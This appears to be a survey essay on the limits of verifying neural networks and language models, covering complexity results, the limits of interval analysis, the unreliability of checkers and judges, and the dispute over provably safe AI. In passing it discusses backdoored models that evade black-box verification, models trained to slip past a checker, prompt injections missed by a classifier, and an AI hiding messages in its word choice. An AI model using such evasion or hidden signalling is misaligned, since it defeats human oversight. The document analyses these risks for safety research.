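Fixed precision makes the problem decidable because the network can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Any very long accepted text therefore contains a stretch that can be removed without changing whether the network accepts it. So if the network accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and an algorithm only has to search up to that length. With arbitrary position vectors, the problem is still decidable, but Sälzer and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

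Unlike the encoders in these results, transformers that generate text use masks, which stop each position from attending to later ones. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a model with masks in which attention picks one position, taking the leftmost or rightmost if there is a tie. They prove that satisfiability for this model is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, even if all numbers have a fixed number of bits. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

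The difficulty comes from counters. A small transformer can require a text to consist of numbered blocks, such as `0000a#0001b#0010c#`, by looking up the previous `#` at each step and checking that the number has increased by one. An N-bit counter forces the text to contain 2^N blocks. Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack such sequences as rows of a tiling, using attention to compare each block with the latest earlier block that has the same number. The resulting transformers have size polynomial in N, but their shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^N) symbols. For N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸, so a tester could try every text of any practical length and wrongly conclude that the transformer accepts nothing.

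A deployed model can't read a text that long, and it uses softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether softmax transformers with fixed precision can describe such sets of texts as compactly. Some restrictions make the problem easier. It is in NEXPTIME if every layer masks later positions and breaks ties by taking the leftmost candidate.

### The cost of an answer

A limit on the prompt's length makes the question decidable, but there are still about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier that can only run the model, without reading its weights, must try them all in the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues state this bound without proof. To see why it holds, suppose a verifier declares a model safe on a set of prompts after skipping one of them. A second model could give the same answers on every other prompt but output something forbidden on the skipped one. The verifier would get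 the same answers from both models, so it would wrongly declare the second one safe too.

The second model is plausible, because a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour on one particular trigger, works this way. Choosing prompts at random doesn't help much, because a verifier that tries half of all prompts will still miss a single bad one half the time. Statistical methods avoid the bound only by making a weaker claim, about what share of prompts are bad rather than whether any are.

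Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs sets of prompts with a structured description, but the description alone isn't enough. A rule that lets each of 20 words stay the same or change to one of eight synonyms is short but allows 9²⁰ prompts (about 10¹⁹), and a verifier that only runs the model and checks its outputs would have to test them all. A practical verifier has to use the model's weights to analyze many prompts at once.

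Reading the weights has its own worst case. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, cite a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that complete verification of neural networks is NP-hard. A complete verifier proves every true property. A small example with ReLU shows why this is difficult. Let x, y and z be 0 or 1, and take the logical condition "x or not y or z":

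```
1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z)  =  1 if the condition holds, 0 if it fails
```

A network can add up one such term for each of m conditions. Its output can reach m if and only if some choice of zeros and ones meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such a choice exists is Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the proof needs an extra part that forces each input to be 0 or 1.

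A complete verifier can split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. The network is linear in each case and easy to analyse, but 300 undecided ReLUs give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Because the problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve it quickly for all networks unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

### True statements that an analysis can't prove

A fast analysis avoids this cost by giving up completeness. Some of its failures come from the shapes in which it stores sets, and neither more computing time nor retraining can remove them entirely. Mirman and colleagues demonstrate this for intervals with three points on a line. The output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2, and each sign must hold as far as possible towards the neighbouring points. A simple network does this:

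```
f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
```

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive for x between −1 and 1. For x between −0.6 and 0.6, its true range is 0.4 to 1. Interval analysis gives each ReLU the range 0 to 0.6 but doesn't track that only one of them can be positive at a time. It therefore returns −0.2 to 1 and can't prove that f is positive.

Another network might do better at 0.6, but none can do so all the way to 1. Any continuous function with the required signs is zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, then the range that interval analysis computes for some interval strictly between them includes that output. So every network that solves the task has an interval on which its output is positive but the analysis can't prove it.

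Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. If nine or more points with alternating labels lie 2 apart, interval analysis cannot prove all the labels within a radius of 0.5 for any such network. At a radius of 0.1, this becomes impossible at 25 points.

Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for slow progress on images. In 2021, the best certified accuracy on the CIFAR10 dataset was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was over 95%. The theorem about three points is weak support for this explanation, because it excludes only proofs that reach the boundary between classes. Earlier work had shown that networks can approximate any continuous function and still have interval bounds close to the true range. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) makes a similar claim for rounded arithmetic. But the existence of such a network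 doesn't mean training will find it.

Linear bounds have a limit of their own, which a 2019 paper by Hadi Salman and colleagues calls a "convex relaxation barrier". It affects methods that replace each ReLU separately with a convex set, a shape without dents. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and

```
y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)        y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
```

The largest possible value of y₁ + y₂ is 2. Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2, so the upper line of its tightest convex set is (input + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, these lines allow y₁ and y₂ to be 1.5 each, for a total of 3. No choice of slopes can improve this bound, because the method already uses the tightest convex set for each ReLU. The error comes from treating the two ReLUs separately. Likewise, the exact softmax bound of Rezazadeh and Davoodi is optimal only among methods that use nothing but the score intervals.

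The analysis can overcome this barrier too, by splitting the example into four cases according to whether each ReLU is active. Every case is then linear, and the bound falls to 2. Describing both ReLUs with one joint shape also works. Both remedies take more computation, and applying them to every group of neurons in a large network again takes an exponential amount.

### Hard families and particular models

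The hardness results all concern algorithms that must handle every network of a given type, and their proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, counters or logical formulas. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, and that the existing verifiers for transformers are all incomplete. A sound analysis can return "don't know" on those constructed networks and still prove useful facts about others. For instance, no algorithm can answer every question about recurrent loops with exact numbers, but the loop h ← 0.5h + x, with x in [−1, 1], still has a simple invariant.

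Complexity theory describes how work grows with problem size across a family of problems, so it doesn't determine how long a proof about one trained model has to be. The proof could be short because the model uses a simple mechanism, or it could be infeasible to find even though the model encodes no puzzle. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformers that can't build large counters and may therefore be easier to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training produces such compact constructions.

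Developers can also choose which model to verify. Jia and colleagues trained networks to have narrow intervals, and interval analysis proved far more about them than about ordinary networks of the same type. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard in general, but that didn't prevent these proofs. A problem can also be hard in practice without a hardness theorem. For example, exploring the generation tree is hard for long texts, even when the checker is a simple string search.

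## Properties of meaning and the problem of specification

Suppose an analysis could compute the exact probability that a medical chatbot's answer passes a checker, a procedure that reads the finished text and returns yes or no. The hospital that runs the chatbot still wouldn't know how often its advice harms patients. A proof needs an exactly stated property, and nobody has an exact definition of "harmful", "true" or "good advice".

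### The argument from meaning

The argument that a better analysis can't close this gap has four premises:

1. People who rely on a model care whether its answers are true, harmless or helpful.
2. These properties depend on what a text means and on who reads it in which circumstances.
3. Meaning is not a simple function of the string of characters.
4. A checker reads only the string.

A checker is a stand-in for the property people care about, so every guarantee applies only to the property as the checker defines it. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own bounds, and write that every evaluation has to choose a checker because harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

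Even a single fact is hard to specify. Suppose a model must not reveal that a company will close its Leeds office in May. If a sentence stating this has six places where the wording can vary, with four options for each, it can be written in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways, and a checker that looks for only one of them misses the other 4,095.

Whether a text is harmful can also depend on who reads it. "Eat some peanuts before your run" is harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with a peanut allergy. A checker that sees only the text has to give the same verdict for both readers, so it is wrong about one of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so an exact rule would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead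 forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

Answers that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. If a model gives a woman's street in one answer and her house number in another, a stranger can find her home by combining them. A checker that examines one answer at a time accepts both.

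No checker can decide in every case whether a program is secure, for the same reason that none can decide whether it finishes. The answer also depends on the program's purpose. A line that deletes every file in a folder is a serious bug in a photo viewer but intended behavior in a clean-up tool.

Some uses of a language model don't depend on the meaning of its output. A program that reads JSON needs valid JSON, and a ban on payments to unlisted accounts concerns only account numbers. In such cases the checker defines the required property, so guaranteeing that every output passes the checker fully guarantees the property.

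The checker could take the whole conversation and the patient's medical record as input. It could then reject the peanut advice only for patients with an allergy, provided the record is complete. Alternatively, it could reject any text that might harm some reader, which is safe but would rule out most medical advice.

A complicated function can still be computable. People use background knowledge to recover meaning from strings, and a large network may do this about as well. Tree exploration could use such a network as its checker, however complicated, as long as the network is deterministic. But proving that the network's verdicts match the meaning would require an exact definition of the meaning, and that definition could itself serve as the checker.

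Finally, a stand-in for a property of meaning can support a true guarantee if it errs in only one direction. For example, if a checker rejects every harmful text along with some harmless ones, an upper bound on the probability that the model's output is rejected is also an upper bound on the probability that it is harmful. The set of rejected texts over-approximates the set of harmful ones. It is difficult to show that the checker misses no harmful text.

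### How far each kind of checker can be trusted

The table lists checkers from the most to the least trustworthy.

| Checker | What it decides | Violations it misses | Acceptable texts it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | whether a listed string occurs | every other wording | warnings that quote the string |
| Grammar | whether the text has the required form | false or harmful content in the right form | valid forms that the grammar leaves out |
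| Type checker | whether operations receive the right kinds of values | wrong results and most security holes | correct programs that its rules can't confirm |
| Static analyser | whether code may contain certain errors | other errors and, if it is unsound, some of these too | safe code, through false alarms |
| Learned classifier | whether a score passes a threshold | known only from tests | known only from tests |
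| Language model as judge | how a model answers a written question | known only from tests, and dependent on the question | known only from tests, and dependent on the question |

This order reflects how predictable the errors are, not how many there are. A string match may miss more leaks than a language model, but people can work out which ones it will miss. For example, BEAVER's email checker misses an address written as "ada at example dot com". BEAVER's lower bound on the probability of a leak is still valid, because a response that contains a listed address reveals it, but its upper bound covers only leaks where the address is written as listed.

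Dalrymple and colleagues similarly rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets is at level 2, and hand-written formal rules for limited properties are at level 3.

Only tests can establish the error rates of classifiers and judges. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measures Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier in commercial use, on two sets of violations. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a language model's verdicts with human labels on 500 responses from models that accept audio.

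| Checker and test | Violations missed | Harmless cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, curated violations | 15% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, AgentDojo prompt injections | 46% | 10% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 1.6% | 13.7% |

*SARSteer* reports the judge's miss rate as 3 in 500, but only 186 of those responses were unsafe, so it missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses. The paper also calls the judge's bias strictly one-sided and treats its counts as upper bounds on harm. The judge did overcount, flagging 226 responses instead of 186, but it also missed three unsafe ones, so it can err in both directions.

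In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. For Fanar, one of the three, the ratio of misses to false flags was about 14 to 1 with one prompt, 20 to 1 with another, and 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge errs on the side of flagging. Rewording the judge's prompt also changes the checker, and so changes the property that a bound describes.

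Narrow questions give better results. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a judge decides only whether a response matches a reference answer. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 95–96% of 100 examples, and the annotators agreed with each other on 97%. However, the judge returned no valid verdict for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as "no match". A sound analysis would have to leave them unresolved.

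Language models used as judges can also mistake a difference in wording for a difference in meaning. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports high agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators about household hazards. But when one description had a paper wrapper caught in a hair straightener and another had a hair straightener lying on a document, people recognised the same fire risk in both, while GPT-4o treated them as different hazards.

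The best defence of judges is that people disagree too. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *MUSE* (2026), kappa for one way of sorting responses was 0.61 between judge and humans and 0.56 between humans, but for another way it was 0.57 between judge and humans and 0.69 between humans. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other on every measure, though on just 80 examples.

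These results support using a judge in place of another annotator, but they don't supply an exact property. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people sometimes dispute whether anyone was harmed. The probability of a harmful response therefore has no single correct value. An analysis could instead bound the average share of a fixed panel that would call a response harmful, but its checker would have to predict the panel's votes on every text.

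### Adding the checker's error to a bound

Suppose an analysis has proved that the checker rejects a response with probability between L and U. The probability of a real violation differs from the probability of rejection in two ways:

```
F = P(the checker rejects a response that is no violation)
M = P(the checker accepts a response that is a violation)

P(violation) = P(rejection) − F + M
L − F  ≤  P(violation)  ≤  U + M
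```

F and M are probabilities under the model's own distribution for this prompt. Published tests report something else: the share m of violations that the checker misses and the share f of harmless cases that it rejects. If these rates also held for the model's responses, they would give

```
P(rejection) = (1 − m) · P(violation) + f · (1 − P(violation))
P(violation) = (P(rejection) − f) / (1 − m − f)        if m + f < 1
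```

Take Llama Guard as the checker, with a proved rejection probability between 0.10 and 0.20. The two pairs of error rates in the table lead to different conclusions:

```
m = 0.15, f = 0.09:      P(violation) between 0.013 and 0.145
m = 0.46, f = 0.10:      P(violation) between 0 and 0.227
```

False alarms alone can reverse a verifier's conclusion. If 1% of a model's responses to a prompt are unsafe and the judge in *SARSteer* keeps its measured error rates, the judge rejects about 14.5% of all responses. A verifier that calls a prompt risky when the probability of a violation is above 10% would then call this prompt risky. That result would be correct about the judge's rejections but misleading about the model, because only 1% of its responses are unsafe.

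A classifier's error rate often doesn't transfer from a test set to a model's responses because it is an average over the examples in that test set. Suppose a toxicity classifier misses 1% of crude insults and 60% of polite contempt. If 95% of the violations in the test set are crude insults and the rest are polite contempt, the classifier misses about 4% of them. If 90% of a model's toxic responses are polite contempt and the rest are crude insults, the classifier misses about 54% of them. *MUSE* reports a related problem in its own test. The researchers chose the examples according to the judge's verdicts, so the raw agreement isn't representative of the model's usual responses.

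Training a model against the checker can increase the share of violations that the checker misses. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 responses are violations and the checker misses four of them. If the developer trains the model until the checker finds no violations, and those four remain, the checker misses every violation that is left. A perfect bound on the probability that the checker rejects a response is then 0, but the probability of a violation is 0.0004. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this risk as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

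A developer can estimate M directly by having people label responses that the model wrote for this prompt and the checker accepted. If they find no violation among 300 such responses, M is below 1% with 95% confidence. The combined upper bound is then U + 0.01, so a proof that lowers U from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ lowers the combined bound only from 0.011 to about 0.01.

Wadhwa and colleagues point out that benchmarks and attack tests use the same checkers, so unreliable checkers make those results unreliable too. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers those tests to a proof, but it doesn't make the bound more informative about harm.

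### The dispute over formal guarantees for AI

Some researchers nevertheless want proofs of safety for the most capable AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that even a system far more intelligent than people can't do what is provably impossible. A proof may be hard to find, but a simple program can check it, so people can rely on it even if an untrusted AI system wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that without a proof, hostile AI systems will find whatever weaknesses the tests missed.

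Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI tools to write ordinary code together with a proof, so their plan doesn't depend on bounding language models, whose inner workings they call "far too messy" for easy verification. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a small example in which researchers used an automated tool to turn a network that had learned to add into Python code, then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact definition, but a requirement that a system never lie, which Tegmark and Omohundro also mention, would first need an exact definition of lying.

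Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteeing an AI system's safety with a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that testing can't replace this approach. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They accept that the model of the world may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven property holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

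Critics see this gap between model and world as the main problem. Engineers proved properties of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers several critics, including Andrew Dickson. One objection is that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require a molecular simulation of the whole human body.

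Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a sound over-approximation, not an exact prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, she would count it as harmless. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. But the test covers only one route to harm, and a dangerous sequence that someone delivers into cells by other means could still pass.

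In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. He also objected that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when asked about feasibility, but near-future AI when asked why guarantees matter. He supports verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

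Some of the disagreement is about what advocates promise. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that a specification may include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate. The two sides are closer on language models than they appear. Ammann writes that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable because natural language is so open a domain. Omohundro, commenting on her post, agrees that computing intervals and zonotopes is unlikely to be practical for transformers.

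He prefers a gatekeeper, a program between the AI system and the world that allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof. For DNA synthesis, a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the gatekeeper would refuse all others. The gatekeeper would only have to compare strings, because the board would already have answered the hard biological question of which sequences are safe.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system, however much computing power it has, leaves some cases undecided because they contain more information than its rules can capture. Like Rice's theorem, this limit still allows a gatekeeper to approve the cases it can prove and refuse the rest.

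Official assessments are cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave, but further work may help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI and predicts that AI coding tools will make it cheaper.

In 2024, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, according to the programme thesis by its director, Ammann (*Safeguarded AI*). ARIA later cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine learning (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* page). In November, it described a broader toolkit that also covers software and hardware verification (ARIA, 2025).

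A gatekeeper works best when the AI system's output is an action with a precise format. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of such actions and explicitly excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because checking them would require interpreting what the output means. But when a person reads a model's answer, the text itself can cause harm.

Ammann proposes limiting hidden messages by requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. This could work for a calculation with a single result, but if a sentence has 4,096 acceptable wordings, the system can convey up to 12 bits through its choice of wording, and up to 120 bits in a paragraph of ten such sentences.
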